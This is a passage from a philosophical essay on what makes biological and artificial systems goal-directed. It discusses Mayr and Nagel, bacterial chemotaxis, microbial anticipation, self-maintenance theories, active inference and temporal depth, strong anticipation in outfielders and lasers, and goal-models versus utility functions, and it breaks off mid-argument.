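Nagel, who defined goal-directedness by how a system behaves and how its variables are related, attacked Mayr's account in 1977 using the example of the knee-jerk reflex. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. The nervous system appears to program this response, yet few people would say that the kick has a goal. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, attributes this to the reflex's lack of persistence, since the leg kicks once and does not kick again if something blocks it.

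Mayr replied that some reflexes are teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye when an object approaches. He suspected that the knee-jerk was an irrelevant property of certain nerves, like the sound a heart makes. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on whether the reflex was useful to the animal's ancestors, and Mayr had said that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. If past usefulness separates the blink from the knee-jerk, then selection helps determine whether a reflex is teleonomic, a role Mayr had given to the program.

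Nagel also objected that nobody can see the program that controls an embryo or a salmon. People recognise goal-directed processes without inspecting any program, so he concluded they must rely on something else. Okasha answers that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. A doctor can recognise an infection from a fever even though the infection consists of microbes.

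Genetics raises a more serious difficulty. Okasha doubts that the genome is a program, because cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings, and development often depends on outside triggers. Nahas points out that biologists in the 1950s already had an alternative view of DNA, as a store of information that the whole cell uses rather than a master molecule. Open programs do not remove the problem, since Mayr still needed the program to start the process. If a change in day length starts a bird's migration by altering its hormones, it seems arbitrary to attribute the migration to the genes alone.

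### A represented end point without a forecast

Okasha proposes keeping Mayr's idea of an internal cause but replacing the genetic program with an inner state that represents the end point. In the simplest case, this state is the reference in a feedback loop. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists already attribute representations to parts of the brain whose workings no one is aware of. Okasha thinks representation is a sounder notion than that of a genetic program.

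This requires a represented goal but no prediction, and controller A already represents a goal without predicting anything. Anyone who accepts the repair therefore moves closer to Pezzulo's view without accepting that the system must predict.

Okasha does not claim that the repair covers everything biologists have called goal-directed. Nagel had already ridiculed the idea that a tadpole's genes contain something like a desire to become a frog. Okasha's version requires less than a desire, but it still seems to require some state of the tadpole that represents the adult form. If there is no such state, he still has reason to doubt that all the processes called goal-directed form one natural kind.

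### What the plankton are after

Selection can give an animal a goal that differs from the reason the goal evolved. For example, some plankton follow the light, and doing so probably protects them from predators. Larry Wright, who gave this example, thought the benefit was a constant oxygen supply. Okasha corrects the biology but keeps the distinction. If an experimenter used a lamp to draw the plankton to a depth with the right light but just as many predators, they would reach their goal without the behaviour serving its function.

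Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha finds that case less clear. Suppose a swallow flies south, reaches a warm place and therefore survives the winter. If survival is the benefit, reaching the warm place is beneficial too, because it leads to survival. Either could count as the function, so the goal and the function could be the same. In the plankton example they differ, because light and safety only tend to occur together.

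*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), a critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, gives a similar example. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets and panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. Their ancestors did well by responding to shiny horizontal surfaces. This response requires no information about what will happen to the eggs, and the insects keep making the mistake because they lack that information.

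### How a bacterium finds food

Mayr's list of goal-directed behaviour included a bacterium's movement towards oxygen. The best-studied case of this kind is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also swims towards sugars and amino acids. It swims by rotating thin filaments. When the filaments turn one way, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then heads off in a new and largely random direction. Berg and Brown tracked single cells under a microscope for *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli analysed by Three-dimensional Tracking* (1972) and found that a run typically lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

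The cell drifts towards food over many runs, although it cannot steer towards it. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so runs in a good direction last longer than runs in a bad one.

To do this, the bacterium has to detect improvement, and its receptors provide a short memory. When food molecules bind to the receptors, they quickly reduce a chemical signal inside the cell that causes tumbling. A slower reaction, called adaptation, then attaches small chemical groups to the receptors, which brings the signal back to its usual level even if the food is still there. Because adaptation lags behind binding, the attached groups reflect how much food there was a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects how much there is now.

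Segall, Block and Berg measured the time scale in *Temporal Comparisons in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (1986) by fixing cells to glass and giving them brief pulses of attractant. The cells behaved as if they compared the last second with the three seconds before it. Suppose the concentration rises steadily by *g* each second. The average over the last second is then 0.5*g* below the present value, and the average over the previous three seconds is 2.5*g* below it. So

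recent average − earlier average = 2.5*g* − 0.5*g* = 2*g*.

The result is positive when the cell is swimming towards food, negative when it is swimming away, and zero where food is evenly spread, however much there is. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell about 90 degrees off course in ten seconds, so older readings would come from a different heading.

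The cell's rule works because a direction that has been good for the last few seconds is usually good for the next second. Like the heater controller that adds four minutes' worth of warming, the cell extends a trend. It does not predict what a tumble will do or compare possible movements.

The bacterium is also a problem for Okasha's repair. It compares the present with the recent past, and neither represents a place with plenty of food. Adaptation returns the signal that controls tumbling to the same level in rich and poor water, so that level cannot represent food either. If a goal needs a represented end point, one of Mayr's standard examples may not have a goal. The alternative is to count a preferred direction of change as a goal, as Heylighen and Joslyn do when they allow a goal to be a gradient.

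### Microbes that prepare in advance

Some microbes respond to one event in a way that suits a later one. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie reported an example in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008). *E. coli* becomes warmer when it enters a mammal's mouth, then runs out of oxygen further down the gut. The researchers warmed bacteria from 25 to 37 °C while oxygen was plentiful. The bacteria turned down genes needed to use oxygen, and the overall change in gene activity resembled their response to losing oxygen.

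Warmth might have this effect for a chemical reason unrelated to guts. To test this, the researchers grew bacteria in conditions that reversed the natural pattern, so that oxygen rose after the temperature did. Within about a hundred generations, the link between the bacteria's responses to temperature and oxygen had largely disappeared. An unavoidable effect of heat on the cell's chemistry would be very unlikely to disappear so quickly.

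Mitchell and colleagues found a similar link between two sugars in *Adaptive Prediction of Environmental Changes by Microorganisms* (2009). In the gut, *E. coli* usually meets lactose before maltose. Lactose switched on the genes for digesting both sugars, but maltose did not switch on those for lactose, which counts against a general response to sugar. Bacteria exposed to lactose first also did better when they moved on to maltose. After about 500 generations with lactose but no maltose, the bacteria no longer switched on the maltose genes early.

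The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell that creeps over damp surfaces, adjusts its behaviour within its own lifetime. *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events* (Saigusa, Tero, Nakagaki and Kuramoto, 2008) reports an experiment in which slime moulds crawled along a narrow lane at 26 °C and 90% humidity. The researchers then exposed the moulds to three ten-minute spells of cooler, drier air (23 °C and 60% humidity) at regular intervals, such as every hour. The moulds slowed down each time. After the dry spells stopped, many still slowed down around the time the next one would have come. In some, a single dry spell hours later made the periodic slowing resume.

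It is more accurate to say that the slime mould predicts for itself than that evolution predicts for *E. coli*. No individual bacterium needs to have experienced lactose followed by maltose, and if a researcher withholds the maltose, the bacterium does not learn from the error. Only the lineage changes, as mutants that do not waste effort preparing for maltose leave more descendants. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023) describes natural selection in general as a long process of "pre-decision" that settles in advance how an organism will respond to each kind of situation.

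In this respect *E. coli* is like controller C. But C's installer had to reason about leftover heat, whereas selection only retained what had worked, so there may have been no forecast at any stage. The bacterium still clearly anticipates in the broad sense, since it acts now in a way that suits a later state. The link between the sugars also carries information about the future, because an observer who knew of it could guess that maltose often follows lactose. But this information concerns what happens next whatever the bacterium does, so the link is not yet a world model.

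The slime mould stores the interval between dry spells, which it could not have inherited from its ancestors. Saigusa and colleagues explained this with a model of many chemical oscillators, in which those that match the rhythm of the dry spells synchronise and keep oscillating for a while. This counts as forecasting an event, if anything this simple can. There is still no sign that the mould estimates what would happen if it did or did not slow down.

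### Goals of the organism's own

Several philosophers and biologists think that natural selection explains where organisms came from but not what makes a goal the organism's own. In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich argue that the goal comes from self-maintenance. The heart pumps blood, the vessels direct it, and the blood keeps the heart and the vessels alive. Each part channels some process, depends on other parts and helps to keep them going. The activity of the whole therefore sustains the conditions that make it possible. On this account, the organism's goal is its own continued existence, and it can have that goal without representing it or predicting the future. A thermostat has no goal of its own in this sense, because controlling the room's temperature does not maintain the thermostat.

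DiFrisco and Gawne describe an animal that poses a problem for the view that an organism's goal is to maintain itself. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, liver damage and bleeding in the gut, and they die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep away from females live longer. If the goal is to stay alive, this behaviour defeats it. Natural selection easily explains the behaviour by the number of offspring it produces. Defenders of self-maintenance can reply that the line of descent maintains itself, but then the goal no longer belongs to the individual male.

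Denis Walsh's ecological account starts from what organisms do in their surroundings. In a passage quoted by Desmond, he describes agency as a capacity "to pursue goals" by responding to the environment and to the organism's own constitution in ways that promote those goals. Walsh emphasizes affordances, the opportunities that surroundings offer a particular organism. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda says any such theory must find a place for agency among ordinary causes and show that some explanations need it.

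Nahas, who is sympathetic to Walsh, sees a trade-off between these accounts. The self-maintenance theory explains how matter must be organised for something to have purposes, but it explains less about the variety of goals that organisms pursue. The ecological theory explains that variety better but risks leaving unclear which systems it applies to. Walsh's definition, as Desmond quotes it, seems to include thermostats unless one adds a condition on where the goals come from.

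Desmond himself doubts that goal-directed behaviour is enough for agency, because a mechanism shaped by selection can often produce such behaviour. He looks for agency where inherited tendencies conflict. When a lion approaches a feeding gazelle, hunger inclines the gazelle to stay and fear inclines it to run. If neither tendency is decisive, it may move a little way off and watch whether the lion follows. Desmond admits that it is hard to tell whether an animal is really weighing its options or following a complicated inherited rule. Even if the gazelle is only following such a rule, moving off to see what the lion does next seems a better candidate for foresight than anything the bacterium does.

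The biologist Michael Levin attributes goals to cells and tissues as well. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he proposed classifying systems by how large and how distant in time their goals can be. A single cell controls conditions in and just around itself. Cells that join into a tissue can work towards something much larger, such as the shape of a limb, and the whole animal has goals that none of its tissues has.

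One of his group's experiments bears on Nagel's tadpole. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) produced frog tadpoles with eyes, jaws and other facial parts in the wrong places. During metamorphosis, the parts moved by unusual routes to roughly normal positions in many of the animals. Fixed movements should have left them misplaced in the frog, so the result is evidence against a bare list of instructions. It is what one would expect if the tissue compared its present shape with some record of the right one, but it does not show that such a record exists, because local interactions between neighbouring parts might produce the same result.

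### The case against biological agency

DiFrisco and Gawne recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other involves mental representations, which only animals with complex nervous systems have. They think this leaves nothing for a general notion of agency to explain. Despite any disagreement with Mayr about programs, they share his view that evolved goal-directedness needs no foresight.

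DiFrisco and Gawne mainly argue that a system's behaviour does not determine what its goal is. Animals reliably grow old and die, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks that death is their goal. They ask whether a stem cell that fails to develop and dies had the goal of developing or of dying. If a biologist says that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing, researchers cannot remove the goal to see whether the wound still heals, but they can block a signalling molecule and observe the effect. DiFrisco and Gawne also object to Levin's suggestion that simple systems have a small amount of what humans have. They point out that birds evolved from wingless dinosaurs, and that it explains nothing to say those dinosaurs could fly a little.

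The science writer Philip Ball had argued the opposite in a 2023 survey for the John Templeton Foundation. He treated agency, like immunity or metabolism, as a real phenomenon that biologists can study without giving up standard evolutionary theory. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, he complained that DiFrisco and Gawne had criticized too broad a target, but he agreed that anyone who claims that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency would need very strong evidence.

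DiFrisco and Gawne are persuasive about that stronger claim. If agency is supposed to do something that no mechanism does, its defenders should be able to name an experiment that would reveal the difference. Their own equation of goals with adaptation is less convincing. A stag's antlers are an adaptation, but as Okasha observes, it makes no sense to ask what goal the antlers have. The plankton's adaptation is probably to avoid predators, but the lamp experiment shows that they keep their exposure to light steady. An experimenter can establish this without any report from the plankton or knowledge of their evolutionary history. So DiFrisco and Gawne seem to go too far when they say that goals have no empirical basis in creatures that cannot report them.

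Levin's group has tried a similar intervention on growth. Flatworms can regrow a whole body from a piece of the trunk. Durant and colleagues (2017) briefly treated such pieces with a chemical that blocks the channels between cells, which alters the pattern of voltages across the tissue. About a quarter grew a head at each end. Most of the others looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again weeks later, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. The treatment had made a lasting change that was not visible in the worms' normal bodies. Levin takes this to be a stored target for growth. But the chemical also interrupts other signals between cells, so the pieces may have no target and may simply have started growing from a different state.

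## The view that a goal is a modelled future state

On one view, a system has a goal only if it represents a future state and acts because of that representation. The view takes as standard cases like that of a man who takes an antibiotic for flu because he wants to be well and believes the drug will help. Antibiotics don't work against flu, but he clearly still has the goal of getting well. By contrast, a flatworm fragment that grows a head at each end may never have had a target shape.

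This view makes the cases of the dried-up stream and the empty mousehole simple to explain, because the goal is whatever the salmon or the cat has in mind. As with Mayr's programs, nothing in the future has to act on the present.

Woodfield (1976), in *Teleology*, treated wanting as the core case. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983), who reviewed the book, explain his analysis with the flu patient, who took the drug because he wanted to cure his flu and believed the drug would help. In response to counterexamples, Woodfield added that the want and the belief must start and sustain a further desire to take the drug, and that this desire, together with a belief that the moment is right, must produce an inner state that controls the act. He also had a broader concept, which covers behaviour that comes from inner states sufficiently like wants and beliefs.

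On this account, feedback explains how a system reaches a goal but not what it is to have one. A fish struggling in a net is trying to escape even if it never does, and even though its senses do not control every twist of its body. Woodfield suspected that people find it natural to credit a thermostat with a purpose partly because its builder had one. He also distinguished goals from benefits by imagining a calf that sucks the tip of the cow's tail because of a genetic fault. He thought sucking the tail would be the calf's goal, although it does the calf no good. The objection that the calf wants milk and has mistaken the tail for a teat helps Woodfield's case, because it also appeals to what the calf wants.

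Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, objected that many things with goals, including simple organisms, parts of organisms and machines, cannot want or believe anything. Woodfield's broader concept was supposed to cover such cases, but Nagel ridiculed it by mocking the idea of desires in a tadpole's genes. Okasha agrees that growth is not much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal. He adds that Woodfield may still be right that people who attribute goals to growing tadpoles are partly projecting human psychology onto them.

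Nagel's objection works only if the tadpole's growth really is directed at a goal. A defender of the view can deny that, but must then say that much of what Mayr and Levin call goal-directed only looks that way. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues raise a different objection that is harder to avoid. They accept the analysis but think that desire and belief may be as puzzling as the behaviour they are supposed to explain. To apply the view to animals and machines, one needs a description of these states that does not already assume a mind.

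### Predictive models

In *Anticipatory Systems*, drafted in 1979, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (2012) defines an anticipatory system, strictly speaking, as one whose present change of state depends on future circumstances. Science normally rules out such systems because causes come before their effects. But a system can contain a model of itself and its surroundings that runs ahead of events, and can use the model's predictions to control what it does now. A good model can "pull the future into the present", and the system then behaves in many ways as if the future were affecting it.

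The psychologist Kenneth Craik explained in 1943 why such a model would be useful. In a passage that Stepp and Turvey (2009) quote in *On strong anticipation*, he wrote that an organism with a "small scale model" of the world and its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best and react to situations before they arise.

Rosen's notion covers much more than Craik's. He thought much of biological behaviour depends on models, even at the level of molecules. One of his examples is a chain of chemical reactions in which the first substance activates an enzyme that works near the end. A rise in the first substance means more material will soon reach that enzyme, and the activation prepares the enzyme for it. Rosen counted the first substance as a predictor of the later substance. By that standard, *E. coli*, which switches on its maltose genes when it meets lactose,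 also has a predictive model. Neither the enzyme nor the bacterium estimates what would happen if it did something else, so Rosen's definition alone does not identify the systems Craik had in mind.

### Expecting a result and acting for it

A system can even predict the result of its own action without acting for the sake of that result. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes a device called an anticipatory classifier, which has the form

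condition → action + expected result.

When a practised driver brakes at a red light, the light triggers the braking. The driver also expects the car to slow down, but this expectation is used to check the result, and the habit becomes stronger if the car does slow down. With a true goal, the system starts from a desired state, compares it with the world, finds a mismatch and looks for an action that would remove it. The driver once had to decide to stop at red, and has to decide again if an ambulance sounds its siren behind the car.

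Castelfranchi thinks people often confuse their goal with an effect they expect when they explain their own conduct. A decent person may expect to feel guilty if they cheat, and avoiding that guilt may reinforce their refusal to cheat. It does not follow that they refuse in order to avoid guilt, since their goal is usually to be honest.

In the editorial *Intentional action*, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2009) asked how organisms get from action guided *by* representations of the future to action guided *toward* them. Both kinds differ from merely goal-oriented behaviour, which serves an end that nothing in the system represents. Castelfranchi calls such an end a function. Safety from predators is probably a function in this sense for the plankton that follow the light.

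This is a better account of goals than one based on anticipation alone, but it requires less foresight than it seems to. Castelfranchi describes true goals as set-points in the cybernetic sense, so Controller A seems to meet his criterion without predicting anything. The driver who brakes from habit does not meet it, even though he predicts correctly.

### Where two classifications put goals

In 2003, the cognitive scientist Martin Butz and his colleagues Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard sorted anticipatory behaviour into four grades, according to what the system predicts and how it uses the prediction. Implicit anticipation, found in Controller C and *E. coli*, involves no prediction, because evolution or a designer has already fitted the behaviour to what usually comes next. In payoff anticipation, the system predicts only how good each action will be, as an animal does when it relies on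 a cached value. Sensory anticipation uses predictions to prepare perception, for example by directing attention to where something is about to appear. State anticipation, which includes planning, is the only grade in which predictions of future states directly influence the choice of action.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes four kinds of agent. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to what it currently perceives. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently perceive, using information about how the world changes and what its own actions do, but it still chooses by rule. A goal-based agent has a description of the situations it is trying to reach, and it predicts the results of its possible actions. A taxi at a junction may have a map of every road in the city, but whether it should turn left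 depends on its destination. A utility-based agent also has a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically, so it can trade speed against safety or weigh a likely small success against an unlikely large one.

Russell and Norvig thus require a goal-directed agent both to represent a goal and to predict what its actions will do. A model-based reflex agent does not qualify, because it has a world model but no goal. By this standard, controller B has a goal and controller A does not, although A passes Castelfranchi's test.

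The requirement of a prediction is not entirely clear. Butz, Herbort and Pezzulo (2008), in *Anticipatory, Goal-Directed Behavior*, call predictive ability only the first step, because a system also has to turn its predictions into decisions. They describe two ways to do this. A system can store what each action leads to and search for an action that leads to the goal, or it can store an inverse model, which maps goals directly to actions. For the heater, an inverse model could be the table of thresholds that would let controller C match B. A controller with this table changes its behaviour when its goal changes, but predicts nothing when it chooses an action. Butz and colleagues still count an inverse model as a world model, though a rather limited one.

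### Free energy and temporal depth

In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) try to say how much foresight a goal requires. They start from the free energy principle, Friston's theory that organisms and other self-organising systems behave as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

The theory describes a system as having a generative model, which gives the probability of different observations under different hidden states of the world. The system observes *o*, cannot directly observe the hidden state *s*, and has a belief *Q(s)* about it. Under the model *m*, the free energy is

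F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o, m)].

The term −log P(o | m) is the surprisal, which is high when the model gives the observation a low probability. The KL term measures how far the system's belief is from the belief it ought to have after the observation. This term is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

Suppose that in a woman's model, a cup of tea is equally likely to be hot or cool, and steam appears over 80% of hot cups and 20% of cool ones. She sees steam, which had a probability of 0.5 in her model, so the surprisal is 0.69, using natural logarithms. She should now be 80% confident that the tea is hot. If she stays at 50%, the KL term is 0.22 and the free energy is 0.92, allowing for rounding. If she moves to 80%, the KL term falls to zero and the free energy falls to 0.69. After that, she can reduce the free energy only by acting so that she observes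 something more probable under her model.

Beni and Friston give the example of an organism that is too warm. It can update its beliefs and conclude that it is hot, or it can move into the shade, which brings its temperature back to what its model predicts. Here "predicts" means that the model treats a normal body temperature as the expected one, which requires no forecast. The organism corrects departures from that temperature much as controller A does. The theory thus treats a built-in preference as an expectation, and Beni and Friston themselves present this part of it as a modern form of the cybernetic account.

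Expected free energy looks forward. A system that computes it has a model in which its own actions cause its later observations, so it can ask what each possible action would bring. For each action,

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain.

The cost of an observation is high when the system does not expect to have it, as with the pain of a scalded tongue. Information gain is how much the action should reduce the system's uncertainty. Beni and Friston describe a woman who wants to drink her tea and can add cool milk or take a careful sip. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding milk has an expected cost of 0.2 bits, because the tea may end up too cold, and gives her no information. A sip has an expected cost of 0.5 bits but shows her whether the tea is hot, an information gain of 1 bit if she thinks the chances are even. The expected free energy is then 0.2 for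 the milk and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the sip, so she sips first, even though that is the more painful option.

Beni and Friston call the ability to model the results of future actions temporal depth, and make it their criterion for the advanced kind of goal-directedness that agents have. A person can intend a future state that may never come about, but the weather cannot, because nothing in it represents what would follow if it did something else. They say evolution cannot either, because selection takes place among organisms that are actually competing now, whereas an agent can compare courses of action that it never takes. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up animals, but in their view a level of this hierarchy has the advanced kind of goal-directedness only if it has temporal depth.

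*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, 2026) describes a small agent of this kind. It stands in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, and does not know which is which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it has to stay there. The researchers let it look only one step ahead, so it could not foresee that the cue would lead to cheese. It still visited the cue first, because doing so yields one bit of information, while entering an arm blindly yields none. The agent has separate parts for beliefs and preferences, so it can represent being at the junction while preferring to see cheese. This is close to Woodfield's pairing of belief and desire, but it does not assume that the agent has a mind.

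Temporal depth is a reasonable criterion, but the paper's supporting argument about memory is weaker. Beni and Friston say that cooling tea is "Markovian", meaning that its next state depends only on its present one, and that an agent is not, because it takes future outcomes into account. But an agent's beliefs about the future are part of its present state, as they acknowledge when they reject backward causation. If the description includes those beliefs, the agent may be just as Markovian as the tea, and the difference between them lies in what their present states contain.

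The criterion also comes in degrees. Controller B predicts the effect of switching off over the next four minutes, so it has a little temporal depth. Beni and Friston do not say how much a goal needs. They say they do not regard other kinds of goal-directedness as counterfeit. On that reading, they have described one important kind of goal, and a defender of cybernetics could accept everything they say about it.

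### The cooling cup of tea

Beni and Friston attribute a modest goal to cooling tea, thermal equilibrium with the room. They say that one can model the cooling as negative feedback, and that from Wiener's point of view there is "some form of purposiveness" in it. If so, the cybernetic view would count far too many systems as goal-directed, which would strengthen the case for requiring a model.

The scheme that Wiener published with Rosenblueth and Bigelow in 1943 does not support this. It requires purposeful behaviour to be active, and hot tea arguably counts as active because it gives off its own energy. Iced tea in the same room would be passive, because it takes its heat from the air. But the same physical law brings both to room temperature, so it would be strange if only one had a purpose.

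The requirement of an error signal is more decisive. Suppose tea at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C and loses a tenth of the difference each minute. It cools to 74 °C after one minute and to 68.6 °C after two, more slowly as the gap closes. The gap determines the rate of cooling, as in feedback, but nothing measures it. By Beni and Friston's own description, negative feedback measures a discrepancy and corrects it. A thermostat has a signal distinct from the room's temperature, so the signal can be wrong, whereas the tea has no such signal. If someone holds a match under controller A's thermometer, A will let the room go cold.

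Beni and Friston also say that on Nagel's account every return to equilibrium would count as goal-directed, but his orthogonality condition excludes the cup of tea for the same reason as the marble in the bowl. The comparison that matters is therefore between systems with temporal depth and real feedback systems such as thermostats, rather than between people and cups of tea.

### Food behind a barrier

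A small example shows what temporal depth adds to feedback. In the grid below, S is the starting square, F is food, and the Xs form a wall shaped like a sideways U that opens towards the start. An animal can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  X  X  .  .
S  .  X  .  F
.  X  X  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

A gradient follower smells the food through the wall. The smell gets stronger as the distance falls, measured as squares across plus squares up or down, ignoring the wall. The follower moves only to a square where the smell is stronger. A planner has a map, predicts where each sequence of moves would take it, and picks the shortest one that ends at the food.

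| Animal | Moves | Distance from food, beginning at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient follower | right, then stays | 4, 3, 3, 3 … |
| Planner | up, up, right, right, right, right, down, down | 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

The follower enters the U and gets stuck. The wall blocks it on three sides, and the only way out leads to a square with a weaker smell. It prefers food as strongly as the planner does, but it looks only one square ahead, so it never leaves. The planner's first two moves also take it further from the food. It makes them because it compares where whole routes end, and its route reaches the food in eight moves, while entering the U would leave it stuck three squares away.

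The planner has to look far enough ahead to choose the way round the wall. Suppose it can predict only a few moves and prefers the sequence that ends closest to the food. Entering the U and waiting there leaves it at a distance of 3. Going round the wall leaves it at a distance of 3 after five moves and 2 after six. A planner that looks four moves ahead therefore walks into the U, just as the follower does. It has to look six moves ahead to clearly prefer the way round.

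However, an animal can get around a barrier without planning. If the smell of food cannot pass through the wall and drifts around it, an animal can reach the food by following the strongest trail. An animal could also succeed by using a learned, cached value for each square, or a rule to keep a wall on its right whenever it gets stuck. A bacterium's random tumbles might take it out of the U by chance, in which case it would undergo a temporary loss, but not for the sake of the later gain. To test for planning, an observer would need to move the wall or change the value of the food, which is roughly what the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action in animals require.

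### Anticipation without a model

The main objection to the view is that a system can anticipate the future without modelling it. Daniel Dubois called anticipation weak when it comes from a model and strong when it comes from the system itself. Stepp and Turvey defend strong anticipation with the example of a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball.

The fielder could in principle estimate the ball's speed and direction, apply the laws of mechanics, work out where the ball will land and run there. But there is a simpler method, which requires watching how fast the ball's image rises. Suppose a ball leaves the ground, stays in the air for a time *T* and travels horizontally at speed *v*. Without air resistance, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For someone standing at the landing point, at ground level, the ball is still *v*(*T*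 − *t*) away. The height of its image is proportional to

height ÷ distance = ½gt(T − t) ÷ v(T − t) = gt ÷ 2v,

which increases at a constant rate. If the fielder is standing too far forward, the image speeds up as it rises. If the fielder is too far back, it slows down. So the fielder can move back in the one case and forward in the other, and will arrive where the ball comes down without ever having calculated the place.

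A pair of lasers gives a stranger example. The transmitter receives its own output after a delay *τ*, and the receiver gets the transmitter's signal almost immediately. Stepp and Turvey describe them with the equations

x′(t) = −a x(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

y′(t) = −a y(t) − b sin x(t),

where *x* is the state of the transmitter and *y* that of the receiver. If one moves the transmitter's equation forward by *τ*, it says that x′(t + τ) = −a x(t + τ) − b sin x(t). This is the receiver's equation with x(t + τ) in place of y(t). Subtracting one from the other shows that any difference between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks at the rate *a*. The receiver therefore settles into doing now what the transmitter will do a time *τ* later, even when the transmitter's output is chaotic. In an experiment with real lasers, the receiver's intensity did run ahead of the transmitter's.

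Defenders of models have a good reply about the lasers. Stepp and Turvey define anticipation as one part of a system running ahead of another, so by their definition the receiver anticipates even though it has no goal. The receiver also obeys nearly the same equation as the transmitter, without the delay, so it could be called a model of the transmitter.

The outfielder is a more serious problem, because a fielder certainly has a goal. Stepp and Turvey argue that the method involves no model, since the steady rise of the image and the correctness of the fielder's path depend on each other, and neither stands for the other. That seems right about the running, but less clearly right about the goal. A catch appears nowhere in the rule about the image, just as 20 °C appears nowhere in controller C. The fielder follows the rule to catch the ball, and will stop if the umpire calls the play dead.

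Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, takes a position between the two sides. Pezzulo had argued that real mental activity begins when an organism can represent what is not present and use those representations to guide its conduct. Liu replies that reaching a target depends fundamentally on the body, its surroundings and sensory feedback. An internal model supplements these and speeds up the process, for instance when signals from a moving arm arrive too late to correct it. But Liu still treats a goal as something represented. A thermostat has an end state registered in advance, whereas a Watt governor, the mechanical device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, has none.

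Liu illustrates the value of a model with a shooter who hits the target once in ten shots. A coach simulates ten shots, picks the best one and has the shooter copy it. Liu says the shooter then never misses, but this overstates the gain. If each simulated shot has an independent 10% chance of hitting, the chance that at least one of the ten hits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The simulation still greatly improves the shooter's accuracy, but the shooter already wanted to hit the target before the coach provided it.

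Liu's position seems most defensible for tasks like catching, where present information continues to show which way to move. It explains less about the U-shaped wall. A fielder who cancels the acceleration of the image will run into any fence in the way, and getting round it may require going where the image gives the wrong signal. In such a case a model does more than save time, because without one the fielder may never reach the ball.

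### Goals as models of how the world should be

If a system's goal can differ from its forecast, it may be a mistake to look for the goal in the forecast. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) suggests that an intelligent agent's goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes from theories of the brain that treat both beliefs and goals as predictive models, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly "predicting" actions. On this view, we can describe the distance between what an agent believes and what it wants, and describe the agent as moving towards its goal. A utility function can't express either idea, because it only gives each outcome a number.

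Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow, and goal-models as local but deep. A utility function can score any possible world, usually by a few simple features such as how much people consume. An architect envisioning a great cathedral has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or what gamble between two cathedrals would be acceptable. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other.

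Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already near its goal. A chief executive can steer a company along a steady upward path, but a school student who wants to become a chief executive cannot yet steer there and has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. The gradient follower in the U has the same difficulty. Its goal is clear and only three squares away, but no small correction will take it there. Ngo suspects that even the choice between plans may depend on a kind of steering, in which people pick the plans that best fit their picture of who they are. He calls the proposal inchoate and admits that he does not know what a world model is.

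One of the comments on Ngo's post describes the decision transformer, which is hard for either side to classify. This network learns to predict what players do in recorded games, such as Atari games. To make it play, one tells it that the player eventually wins and uses the moves it predicts. It often plays decently, although it has no utility function, may be unable to estimate how likely a win is, and does not reliably choose the move most likely to produce one. A representation of a future win shapes everything it does, as Woodfield and Castelfranchi would require, but it never works out what a move would lead to, as Russell and Norvig's goal-based agent must.

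## The view that goals depend on the observer's description

The decision transformer is hard to classify by what it represents, but one can ask whether people predict its moves better when they describe it as trying to win. On this view, a goal is part of a useful description of a system, and the system might not represent a goal or forecast anything. But the description has to predict better than the alternatives, because almost anything can be described as having a preference.

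### A utility function for every behaviour

Suppose a utility function can rank whole histories, meaning everything a system has observed and done. Then every behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system with a definite policy π, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

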